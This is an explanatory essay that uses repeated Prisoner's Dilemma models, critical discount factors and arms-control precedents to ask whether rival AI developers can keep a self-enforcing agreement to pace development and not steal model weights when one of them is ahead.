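# Can AI developers keep a self-enforcing peace when one of them is ahead?

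## What would AI developers agree on, and when does an agreement enforce itself?

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps without a court, regulator or police force to compel it, because breaking the agreement would leave that party worse off given how the others would respond. Economists use the idea to explain why some cartels hold their prices, and political scientists use it to explain why rival states keep some of their treaties. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence, where a few companies compete to build the most capable systems and no single authority has power over all of them. Several heads of American AI companies said in September 2026 that they favoured slowing down, but each has reason to worry that if their company slows down, a rival will not.

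The parties to such an agreement would be AI developers, mostly companies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) interpret the two players in their model as profit-maximising firms, and add that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Other writers they cite focus on the two governments, and ask whether each could restrain the other by threatening to sabotage its data centres. The parties rarely have equally capable systems, so the developer with the more capable systems is called the leader, the other is the follower, and the difference between them is the capability gap.

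### The two norms

Suppose the developers agree on two things. They will respect shared safety norms, and they will not steal each other's model weights.

Safety norms could include tests that a model must pass before release, or standards for guarding it from misuse. The most demanding norm is a limit on pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm picks a development speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing), while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the most capable system exceeds the level that safety research can support, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means keeping capabilities within that level. The risk depends on how far the best existing system has overshot, so if a firm overshoots, a norm that only forbids further development would leave everyone in danger until safety research catches up.

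A firm might break such a norm because it would get the extra profit from racing, while both firms would bear the risk of disaster. In the model, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

The second norm concerns weights. RAND, an American research institute, defines them in its 2024 report on securing them as all the learnable parameters that developers derive by training a model on massive datasets. Most of what a developer has paid for is in these numbers, and somebody who copies them gets the model's capabilities without paying for the training.

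A developer's algorithmic insights, meaning what it has learned about how to build and train models well, can be worth stealing too. But according to a later RAND report, a developer can keep weights together on secured servers, whereas insights are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. That makes weights the better subject for an agreement. Copying a rival's weights is a definite act, so two developers could agree on what counts as doing it. They would have a much harder time agreeing on what knowledge an engineer may take to a new employer.

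Call it peace when all parties keep both norms, and defection when a party breaks either of them, by racing or by theft.

### One round of the game

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual model of the temptation to defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game, and in early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists.

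Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. For a developer, cooperating means keeping both norms for one period, say a year. Its own payoff depends on both choices:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Developer cooperates | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| Developer defects | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to race this year. If its rival paces, racing brings T and pacing brings only R. If its rival races, racing brings P and pacing brings only S. The developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, so game theorists say that defection dominates. The rival reasons in the same way, so both race and end up with P, although both would have preferred R.

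AI development may not have this payoff structure. If racing makes disaster likely enough, a developer might do worse by racing alone (T) than by pacing alongside its rival (R), so it would not be tempted to race while its rival paces. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual racing stops being an equilibrium once the risk is high enough. The hard cases are those in which racing is dangerous but a developer still gains from it.

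The argument for defection depends only on the order of the four payoffs, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as ordinal, meaning they show which outcome a player prefers but not how strongly. It also assumes that the payoffs are the same for both players. That assumption doesn't change the result in a single round, because a leader that would gain enormously from defecting and a follower that would gain a little both defect. The size of the gain matters only when the players will meet again.

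### Many rounds

AI developers interact repeatedly. Each releases new models and watches what its rivals release, so it can base its conduct next year on what they do this year.

Repetition does not sustain cooperation if everybody knows when the game will end. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, works through a Prisoner's Dilemma of twenty rounds. Both players defect in round twenty because no rounds follow it. Both can foresee this in round nineteen, so they defect there too, since cooperating would not secure cooperation in the next round. The same reasoning, called backward induction, leads them to defect in every round back to the first.

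The unravelling argument works backwards from a known last round, so it can't start without one. Rasmusen points out that a game that will end at some uncertain date before a fixed deadline still behaves like a finite game, because the time that could remain keeps shrinking. If the game instead has the same chance of ending in every round, the future always looks as long as it did at the beginning, and cooperation can survive. AI developers who all expected one of them to win the contest outright by some fixed year would have a deadline, and a promise to pace could unravel from that year backwards. The promise has a better chance of holding if they think the contest might end at any time, with no date by which it must.

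The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a party gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. At a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 100 next year is worth 90 today, and a payoff of 100 in two years is worth 81. A constant chance that the game will end has the same effect as greater impatience. If that chance is one in ten each year, a developer's effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.81.

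In a Nash equilibrium, no player would benefit by changing its own strategy while the others kept theirs. This allows for empty threats. Suppose a follower threatens to answer any breach in a way that would ruin the follower itself. If the leader believes the threat and never commits a breach, the follower never has to carry it out, so their strategies can be a Nash equilibrium even though the follower is bluffing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to be best responses to each other after every possible history of play, including those in which a player has already defected, so a player that has to punish will want to.

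The simplest strategies that sustain cooperation are trigger strategies, in which a player cooperates until someone defects and then punishes the defection. Under a grim trigger, the punishment lasts forever. In Rasmusen's example, each player gets 5 per round from mutual cooperation, 10 from defecting alone and 0 once both defect. Against a grim trigger, a defector gains 5 in one round and loses 5 in every round after it. If a player values each round half as much as the one before (a discount factor of 0.5), those later losses are worth exactly 5 today (2.5 plus 1.25 and so on), which cancels the gain. A player with a higher discount factor will keep cooperating. Rasmusen concludes that the temptation to defect is slight unless the players are extremely impatient, but this depends on his payoffs, and a larger reward for defecting would require more patience.

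The grim trigger also passes the test of subgame perfection. Once each player expects the other to defect forever, defecting is its own best response, so it is willing to carry out the punishment. Tit-for-tat, the more forgiving rule of copying the other player's last move, generally fails this test. After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players would take turns exploiting each other. They would earn less that way than from steady cooperation, so the victim would do better to ignore the first defection than to punish it.

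Patient players may still fail to cooperate. The Folk Theorem, a family of results in game theory, shows that when players are patient enough and the game is unlikely to end soon, almost any pattern of behaviour can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, including permanent mutual defection. Repetition makes peace possible, but whether the parties reach it depends on what each expects of the other. An explicit agreement helps set those expectations even when nobody can enforce it.

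### Courts, regulators and the injured party

An agreement is self-enforcing when no party gains by breaking it, given how the others would respond. Subgame perfection also requires that the others would want to respond that way if someone broke it.

A contract backed by a court works differently. If a supplier fails to deliver, a judge can award damages large enough to wipe out whatever the supplier gained, whether or not the supplier cares about doing business with that customer again. A regulator that can fine a developer or shut down a training run has the same kind of power. Courts and regulators can both lower T directly, as far as the law allows.

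A self-enforcing agreement does not change T, the payoff from breaching while the other party complies. The injured party has to notice the breach itself and can punish it only through its own later conduct. Under a grim trigger, where the injured party never cooperates again, the violator loses only the difference between R (the payoff when both comply) and P (the payoff when neither does) in each later period, however serious the breach was. This threat deters only a party that expects to be around, and to care, when the punishment arrives.

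### The parity thesis

If the injured party has to do the punishing, a weak party would seem to be a poor enforcer. This suggests a parity thesis, that a peace without an outside enforcer lasts only between equals. In the game above, this would mean that peace lasts only if both sides gain the same amount from defecting.

The thesis has respected precedents, but they fit it less well than one might expect. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes held that people are by nature roughly equal, since "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by stealth or by joining with others. Everyone therefore has a reason to seek peace, and each should give up the right to take whatever he likes if others do too. Promises bind people only "from fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture", much as trigger strategies in game theory deter defection by threatening retaliation. But Hobbes also thought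 that equality leads to war, because people of equal ability have equal hopes of getting what they want, they distrust one another, and the most reasonable defence is to move first. His remedy was a common power strong enough to keep everyone in awe, which a self-enforcing agreement among AI developers would lack.

A century later, David Hume came closer to the thesis in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagined rational creatures who lived among us but were so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could hold no property against our will. Our dealings with them would not count as society, which "supposes a degree of equality". Baier's *Hume on Resentment* takes this to restrict true society to people who are roughly equal. The example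 supports a weaker claim, because Hume's creatures cannot resist at all. A follower that can start racing again, or steal, can still make a leader regret a breach, even from far behind.

In the 1970s parity became a negotiating demand. The first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I, signed in 1972) allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054. According to *SALT II*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's own history, American advantages in warheads and accuracy made up for the difference. Senator Henry Jackson was unpersuaded and asked the Senate "what is wrong with parity". In September 1972 it voted 56 to 35 for his amendment, which urged the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American forces to levels "inferior to" the Soviet limits, as Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson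 Amendment* (2009). In March 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, wrote in the Department of Defense's annual report that there must be "essential equivalence" between the two arsenals, and that the Soviet Union and third parties had to perceive it as well. Jones still used the phrase in *Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, which he wrote to President Carter's defence secretary.

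American officials could not agree on what had to be equivalent. Schlesinger cared most about throw weight, the payload a missile can carry, while Henry Kissinger and his staff preferred to count launchers and missiles with multiple warheads. In 1975 the Federation of American Scientists complained that the Pentagon had come to demand strict equality on any measure where the United States was behind (*Inessential Equivalence, Rigid Response, Firing on Warning, and Waste*, FAS Public Interest Report).

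Strategic stability, as the Pentagon's historians explain Schlesinger's use of the term, meant an arrangement of forces that would tempt neither side to strike first. Equal arsenals are only one possible way to achieve that. In the same report in which he asked for equivalence, Schlesinger wrote that neither country could hope to disarm the other with a first strike, because each would keep enough weapons to retaliate with devastating force. This basic deterrent remained intact, he wrote, even though the Soviets led in throw weight.

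Two developers might be equal in capability, in what they would gain by defecting, in how patient they must be to keep the peace, or in their shares of what the peace brings. Equality in one of these does not guarantee equality in the others, so anyone claiming parity has to specify which kind they mean. For a self-enforcing agreement, the natural place to start is the gain from defecting. Suppose two developers have the same four payoffs and are both patient enough to cooperate. Then one makes a breakthrough that raises only its T, the payoff from defecting while the other cooperates. The follower has the same reasons as before to keep the peace and can punish a breach just as hard, but the leader now has more to gain from a breach. Can mutual cooperation still be an equilibrium?

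## Must defection pay both sides the same for cooperation to hold?

Mutual cooperation can survive a rise in the leader's temptation payoff (T), up to a limit. The limit depends on the leader's other payoffs and its patience, but not on the follower's T.

### What each party weighs up

Take either developer, and suppose its rival follows a grim trigger. Write δ for the developer's discount factor. If the developer keeps the peace, it gets R in every period, which is worth this much today:

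R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

If it defects now, it gets T once. The rival then defects forever, and the developer's best reply is to defect too, since P is better than S. Defecting is therefore worth:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

The developer keeps the peace if cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting:

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and rearranging gives:

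δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The fraction on the right is the developer's critical discount factor, the lowest at which it prefers to keep cooperating. A developer that meets this condition today also has no reason to plan to defect later, because it faces the same choice in every period until somebody defects.

The numerator is the temptation gain, and the denominator is that gain plus R − P, the developer's loss in each period after the peace collapses. The critical discount factor therefore depends on the ratio of the one-off gain to the recurring loss. It is 0.5 if the two are equal, 0.75 if the gain is three times the loss, and 0.9 if the gain is nine times the loss.

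This assumes that peace has a higher payoff than collapse (R > P). Otherwise the fraction is 1 or more, and no amount of patience can sustain cooperation. The assumption fails in a single round of the AI race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where the payoff is 2 for mutual racing and 1 for mutual safety. The dilemma appears once the risk of disaster over the whole game is included. Two players who always play safe can each expect 59 in total, while two who always race can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so both would prefer safety if that risk is above about 13 per cent.

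Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2026), in *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players*, give essentially the same condition for two players who differ in both temptation and patience. Each player must meet a condition that contains only that player's own payoffs and discount factor, so neither player's gain is compared with the other's.

### An unequal pair

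Suppose the two developers have these payoffs:

| | T | R | P | S | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 5 | 3 | 1 | −4 | (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5 |
| Leader | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | (9 − 3) / (9 − 1) = 0.75 |

Peace gives the two sides the highest combined payoff, 6 per period, compared with 5 if either defects alone and 2 if both defect.

At a discount factor of 0.8, keeping the peace is worth 15 to the leader (3 divided by 0.2). Defecting is worth 13, which is 9 now plus 4, today's value of getting 1 in every later period. For the follower, keeping the peace is worth 15 and defecting is worth 9. Both do better by cooperating, even though the leader's immediate gain from defecting is 6 and the follower's is only 2.

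At 0.7, keeping the peace is worth 10 to each developer. Defecting is worth about 11.3 to the leader and 7.3 to the follower, so the leader defects. The follower would prefer to keep the peace, but it can also calculate the leader's payoffs. If it expects the leader to race, it will race too, because pacing alone would give it −4.

Doubling all of the leader's payoffs raises T to 18, R to 6 and P to 2, and leaves S at 0. The leader's temptation gain rises to 12, six times the follower's, but its critical discount factor is still 0.75 because it would also lose twice as much from a collapse. A large company might gain ten times as much from a breach as a small one and still be no more inclined to commit it, if it would also lose ten times as much afterwards.

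Finally, if a second developer identical to the leader replaces the follower, each needs a discount factor of at least 0.75 to cooperate. At 0.7 both defect, so equal temptation is not sufficient for peace. It isn't necessary either, since the unequal pair cooperates at 0.8.

### Four kinds of parity

The parity thesis might still be true of some other kind of equality, but capability, the kind people usually mean when they talk about a leader and a follower, does not appear in the condition. A capability gap matters only through the payoffs, for instance by raising what the leader would get from racing alone. Two pairs of developers with the same gap could therefore have different prospects for peace if racing is lucrative for one pair and mostly dangerous for the other.

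Parity in temptation gain fails as a condition for cooperation, for the reasons already given, and it is also a poor target for negotiators. If the developers in the example have a discount factor of 0.7, raising the follower's T from 5 to 9 would make their temptation gains equal, but both would then want to defect.

Parity in the critical discount factor is more relevant, because this number determines what each party does. The critical discount factors can be equal even when the temptations are very unequal. Suppose a collapse would be so bad for the leader that its P is −3, and that pacing alone would be worse still, with S at −4. Its critical discount factor would be 6 divided by 12, or 0.5, the same as the follower's, although its temptation gain would still be three times as large. But cooperation can hold without this kind of parity too, as long as both critical discount factors are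 low enough. If the parties' actual discount factor is 0.8, critical values of 0.5 and 0.75 are both low enough.

The remaining kind of parity is an equal share of the benefits, which the developers in the example already have, since peace gives each of them 2 more per period than collapse would. At a discount factor of 0.7, this equal division is part of the reason the peace fails. If the follower passed 0.4 per period to the leader for as long as the peace lasted, the leader's R would be 3.4 and its critical discount factor would fall to exactly 0.7. The follower's would rise to 0.6, which is still below 0.7, so the peace would just hold because of the unequal terms. People might object that such terms are unfair, and the condition does not take that into account.

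### The most tempted party decides

Every party must meet its own condition, so whether cooperation holds depends on the party closest to defecting. When all parties have the same discount factor, this is the one with the highest critical discount factor. It need not be the party with the largest temptation gain, as the doubled-payoffs case showed.

The same is true of larger groups. Suppose five developers agree that a breach by any of them ends the peace for all. Four have a critical discount factor of 0.5 and the fifth has one of 0.75. At a discount factor of 0.7, the fifth developer defects and the peace collapses, even though the average critical discount factor is only 0.55. The other four might try to keep a smaller peace among themselves, but each would have to recalculate its payoffs with a rival racing outside the agreement, and pacing would probably be worth less to them.

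If adding a member doesn't change the others' payoffs, it can only make such an agreement harder to sustain, because it adds a condition without removing any. In practice, a new member might also improve those payoffs. For example, an agreement that left out a strong competitor might be worth so little to its members that they would rather race.

### The folk theorem and unequal patience

The folk theorem covers the unequal pair because it does not assume that the players are alike. In its original version, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible and individually rational set of payoffs in a Nash equilibrium. A set of payoffs is feasible if some pattern of play would produce it, and individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the example, each developer can secure 1 by racing, whatever its rival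 does, and peace gives it 3.

The folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew the result long before anyone formally published it, according to *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (2023). A variant for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which players would want to carry out their threats, applies to any feasible payoffs that are better for the players than an equilibrium of the one-round game. Grim triggers are the simplest way to achieve those payoffs. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extended the theorem to a much wider range of payoffs.

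The folk theorem requires players to be "sufficiently patient", and the patience the leader needs increases with its T. If the leader's T rose from 9 to 99, its critical discount factor would be about 0.98. However large T becomes, some discount factor below 1 will still be high enough, so the folk theorem never rules out peace between very unequal parties. But developers can't choose how patient they need to be, and a leader that values next year at 0.9 of this year would break the peace if its T were 99.

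The theorem also allows for lopsided agreements. Suppose the developers let the leader race alone in one period out of ten. The leader would average 3.6 per period and the follower 2.3. Both figures are above 1, so sufficiently patient developers could sustain these terms. They could also sustain equal terms or permanent mutual racing. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) points out that having so many possible equilibria deprives the theory of much of its predictive power. It also concludes that we should not expect such equilibria among many players who see only noisy signs of each other's conduct. This is a bigger worry for an agreement with many signatories than for one between a few leading developers.

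The two developers may also differ in patience. A company that is running out of money might care much less about the distant future than a rich one. If the leader's discount factor is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.55, each exceeds the minimum that developer needs, and the peace holds. If the leader's is 0.7, the peace fails even if the follower's is 0.99. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2014) proves a result of this kind for a game in which T is 4, R is 3 and P is 1. When the players know each other's discount factors, grim triggers sustain cooperation if and only if both discount factors are at least one third.

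A difference in patience can even benefit both parties. Maor and Solan cite Lehrer and Pauzner's finding that players with different discount factors can typically reach combinations of payoffs that are unavailable in any single round. The impatient party takes more early and the patient one takes more later, so both value the arrangement more highly than an even split. But when nobody can enforce the deal, the impatient party will defect after taking its early share if too little is left for it.

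### Punishments that end

Under a grim trigger, a developer that mistakes a rival's permitted training run for a breach ends the peace permanently. Parilina and colleagues study a milder rule. After a first defection, both players defect for a limited number of periods and then return to cooperating. After a second, they never cooperate again. The limited punishment must last long enough to cancel the defector's gain, but it must also leave the injured party willing to resume cooperation.

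The minimum length of punishment depends on the defector's own gain from defecting and its patience. In the example, each period of punishment lowers a defector's payoff by 2, before discounting. At a discount factor of 0.8, two periods are enough to offset the follower's gain of 2, because they lower its payoff by 1.6 and 1.28 in present value. Offsetting the leader's gain of 6 takes seven periods.

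A rule that treated both sides alike would therefore fit one of them badly. Suspending cooperation for two periods would still let the leader profit from defecting. Suspending it for seven would punish the follower far more than deterrence requires, and would also hurt the leader, which gets P instead of R during the suspension. At a discount factor of 0.76, barely above the leader's critical value, the suspension would have to last eleven periods to deter the leader, which is a very long time in AI development if a period is a year. Below 0.75, no suspension is long enough.

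Parilina and colleagues find the same pattern in twenty-round games where mutual cooperation pays 10 and mutual defection pays 3. When both players have a discount factor of 0.8, deterring a player who could get 16 by defecting takes at least two rounds of punishment, and deterring one who could get 11 takes one. Less patient players need longer punishments, so if the player who could get 16 has a discount factor of only 0.47, the minimum is five rounds. Two players with the same temptation may therefore need different punishments. When both could get 15, one round is enough for a player with a discount factor of 0.9, but a player with 0.45 needs three.

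Their game has a known last round, so backward induction rules out cooperation as an exact equilibrium. They use an approximate equilibrium instead, in which no player can gain more than some fixed amount by deviating. Because too few rounds remain near the end for punishment to work, that amount must be at least as large as the most either player could gain by defecting in the last round. Here too, the player with more to gain determines what the pair can achieve.

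### The risk of cooperating alone

The calculations so far assume that each party expects the other to begin by cooperating. The critical discount factor does not depend on S, the payoff from cooperating while the other defects, but S matters a great deal to a developer that is unsure what its rival will do.

Suppose a developer thinks its rival will either play a grim trigger or race from the outset. If the rival plays the grim trigger, then at a discount factor of 0.8 the follower gains 6 by cooperating instead of defecting (15 minus 9), and the leader gains 2 (15 minus 13). If the rival races, a developer that cooperated gets S instead of P for one period and then races as well, so the follower loses 5 and the leader loses 1.

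A developer gains from cooperating if its rival also cooperates, and loses if its rival races. It should cooperate if the chance that its rival cooperates is at least the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. This threshold is 5/11, or about 45 per cent, for the follower and one third for the leader. The follower is much less tempted to break an established peace, but it needs more reassurance to enter one.

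If the follower's S were −20 instead of −4, its critical discount factor would still be 0.5, so peace would still be an equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.8. But to start cooperating, the follower would need to be 78 per cent sure that the leader would keep its word. A follower that fears falling too far behind to catch up during a year of pacing alone could reasonably refuse to start, even if it would keep a peace that it trusted.

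Maor and Solan find a similar requirement for players who don't know how patient their opponents are. In their game, a player with a discount factor of 0.5 must believe there is at least a one in two chance that the other will cooperate. At 0.75, the required chance falls to one in six, because a patient player has more to gain from lasting cooperation. Each player must also be sufficiently confident that the other is confident, and so on without end. Two developers could therefore both be patient enough for peace and still race, because each doubts that the other knows they both are.

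Economists have tried to turn this risk into a stricter test for cooperation. In their 2003 working paper *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, Spagnolo and Blonski objected that the usual models of collusion ignore what players get when others cheat them. They compared the risk of cooperating with the safety of always defecting, and found that cooperation is often implausible even where it is an equilibrium.

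For two identical players, the test has a simple formula. If payoffs are rescaled so that R is 1 and P is 0, with g as the temptation gain and l as the loss from cooperating alone, the usual critical discount factor is g / (1 + g) and the stricter one is (g + l) / (1 + g + l). At the stricter value, a player needs to be exactly 50 per cent confident that the other will cooperate. Between the two values, peace is possible but risky. *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) used payoffs of 120, 90, 40 and 0, for which the usual value is 0.375 and the stricter one about 0.58. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) derived the stricter value from a set of axioms and found that it predicted behaviour well in an experiment, but the derivation covers only symmetric games.

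The 2015 version of *Prisoners' other Dilemma* extends the idea to unequal players and reports that the results are "qualitatively unchanged". Peace passes the test if the product of the two players' gains from cooperating with a cooperator is larger than the product of their losses from cooperating alone. In the original example, at a discount factor of 0.8, the gains multiply to 12 and the losses to 5, so peace passes. The products are equal at a discount factor of 7/9, or about 0.78. Between 0.75 and 0.78, peace is an equilibrium, but the developers might still find it too risky to try.

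Multiplying the numbers makes sense because comparing the products shows whether the two required levels of confidence add up to no more than 100 per cent. Suppose the follower has no idea how confident the leader is and treats every level of confidence as equally likely. The leader cooperates whenever its confidence is above one third, so the follower puts the chance of cooperation at two thirds, which is more than the 45 per cent it needs.

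The two parties' payoffs don't have to be equal here either, and doubling one party's payoffs again makes no difference because it doubles both products. But unlike under the grim-trigger condition, one party's strength can offset the other's weakness. If the follower's S is −20, the pair fails the test at 0.8 and passes from about 0.82. Applying the symmetric formula to the follower alone would give a threshold of 0.92. The unequal test has a lower threshold because the leader needs little confidence to cooperate, which gives the follower a reason to expect that the leader will.

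Developers could also talk first. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, proposes a different critical discount factor for players who can communicate before they choose. Talking might help two developers that both want peace discover that they do. But the leader's promise alone is weak evidence of its intentions. A leader that intends to race would also promise peace, because it gets 9 if the follower believes the promise and only 1 if the follower races too.

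## How does a capability lead change what racing pays?

So far we have assumed that a breakthrough raises only T, the leader's payoff from defecting while its rival cooperates. In practice, a lead would probably change the leader's other payoffs too. If the leader would do well in an open race, the follower's threat to resume racing is a weaker deterrent. If peace would protect the leader's position, the leader has more to lose by breaking it. A leader that might soon win outright also has less reason to keep the peace than one whose lead is about to disappear.

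### The leader's other payoffs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI labs competing for a commercial prize. A lab's chance of winning depends on how early it develops AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of both its rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three were level. Gan chose the 2.5 multiplier to make the labs race at an assumed speed, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate the value of a real lead.

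The same head start would help the leader after an agreement collapsed. In the earlier example, the leader had a T of 9, an R of 3 from mutual cooperation and a P of 1 from mutual racing. If its lead raises P to 2.5, it loses 0.5 in each period of retaliation instead of 2. At a discount factor of 0.8, its present-value loss from permanent retaliation falls from 8 to 2. It still gains 6 by defecting, so it would now defect even though the follower is as willing to retaliate as before. If P rose to 3, the leader would lose nothing from retaliation, and no amount of patience would keep it in the agreement.

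Peace could also be worth more to a leader. If both developers slow down by the same amount, the leader keeps the better product and avoids the expense and danger of a race. If T is 9, P is 2.5 and the discount factor is 0.8, R has to reach only 3.8 for the leader to cooperate.

A secure lead can also reduce how much a lab loses by slowing down. Under Gan's formula, one more month of head start adds 1.9 percentage points to a lab's chance of winning if the two labs are level, 1.5 points if it is already a year ahead, and 0.4 points if it is three years ahead. A lab three years ahead gives up little by pacing, so its T may be only slightly above its R.

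| The leader's situation | T | R | P | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its lead raises only T | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| It would also do well in an open race | 9 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Peace also protects its position | 9 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.62 |
| Racing would add little to its lead | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.67 |

Peace is hardest to keep when the leader could still gain a lot by racing and would also cope well if everybody raced. A leader so far ahead that it has little left to gain might be easier to keep in an agreement than one narrowly in front.

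### Who cuts corners on safety?

In several models of technology races, close contests are more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states that can improve their chances of winning by neglecting safety. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Races are also usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

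Gan gets a similar result for decisiveness, which is how much arriving early matters. In the baseline, three labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, a figure Gan takes from a published scenario. If arriving early mattered half as much, the labs would put in 8 per cent and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 per cent. If it mattered twice as much, they would put in 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the chance would be 81 per cent.

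But a large gap is not always safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), model two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. The more capable version is more likely to win the contest but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the contest lowers a state's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1, which the paper calls enmity.

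The laggard's choice depends on how bad losing would be, multiplied by how well its inferior technology would work. If the result is very small, neither side deploys anything until someone has mastered the technology, so there is no disaster. In a middle range, the laggard waits until it has caught up, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap. When losing would be very bad and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning, it deploys what it has immediately. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better. If the laggard is desperate, the leader may also take more risk, to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

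Negotiators who worry only about the leader's temptation could therefore overlook the follower's. A widening gap might increase the follower's temptation too, if it thinks cutting corners is its last chance. In this model, a follower that is hopelessly behind is less dangerous, and it becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up.

Stafford and colleagues also show that safer technology can make racing more attractive. In one of their examples, where enmity is fairly low, the leader and the laggard can both hold back if the most capable version of the technology has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time somebody deploys it. Below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most capable version they have. A safety advance that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise T, and could tempt both into using a technology they would otherwise have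 left alone.

The players in this model respond only to how much each side currently knows and never punish past conduct. The results are therefore better evidence about what happens without an agreement than about whether one would hold.

The number of rivals also affects how much a firm gains by racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). With more firms, the industry puts more of its resources into speed, and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a firm that stayed out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it might as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

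For these firms, mutual racing is worse than having no AGI at all, but they race because stopping alone would be even worse. That should make the threat of the agreement collapsing more effective. If the leader's P were −5, with T at 9 and R at 3, its critical discount factor would be only 0.43. An agreement might then be hard to start but fairly easy to keep, at least among a small number of firms.

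Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of doom depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few competitors, richer firms may spend more on safety as well as on speed. This is another reason a well-funded leader without close rivals might give up relatively little by pacing.

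### A temptation that grows

A leader's temptation to race may grow even if its lead stays the same number of months. In Gan's full-speed scenario, progress from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists takes 18 months, and it accelerates because AI helps with the research. The first three months cover about 4 per cent of the distance, and the last three cover about half. A constant three-month lead would therefore grow from a slight advantage in capability to a very large one.

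Suppose both developers start with a T of 5, an R of 3 and a P of 1, with a discount factor of 0.8, and the leader's T then grows by 10 per cent each period. Keeping the peace forever is worth 15 to the leader and defecting is worth T + 4, so the leader has reason to comply only while T is at most 11. T passes that limit in the ninth period after the start, when it rises from 10.7 to 11.8.

If both developers can foresee that the leader will race in the ninth period, they both race from the start. The follower plans to race in the ninth period too, which gives cooperation a known end, and backward induction then rules out cooperation in the eight periods before it.

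A follower that failed to see this coming would be even worse off later. With these numbers, a leader that could rely on its rival's trust would do best to keep the peace until the fourteenth period, when its T would be about 19, and then defect. Its long record of good behaviour would therefore be poor evidence of what it would do next.

Uncertainty about the date can stop the unravelling. Suppose that the leader's T stays at 5, but in each period there is some chance that a breakthrough will raise it far above 11 for good, after which both developers race. As long as there is no date by which the breakthrough must come, backward induction has no last period to start from, and the risk only lowers the effective discount factor. A 10 per cent chance lowers that factor from 0.8 to 0.72, well above the 0.5 needed for the leader to keep the peace. The peace can last if the chance is no more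 than 37.5 per cent per period. If the leader's T is already 9, that limit falls to 6.25 per cent.

Growth makes peace harder to sustain only when T grows faster than the value of peace. If T, R and P all grow by 10 per cent each period, the future losses from a collapse grow along with the temptation, and a developer with a discount factor of 0.8 behaves as if it were 0.88. A booming AI industry could therefore make peace easier to sustain, if the developers would share in the boom without racing.

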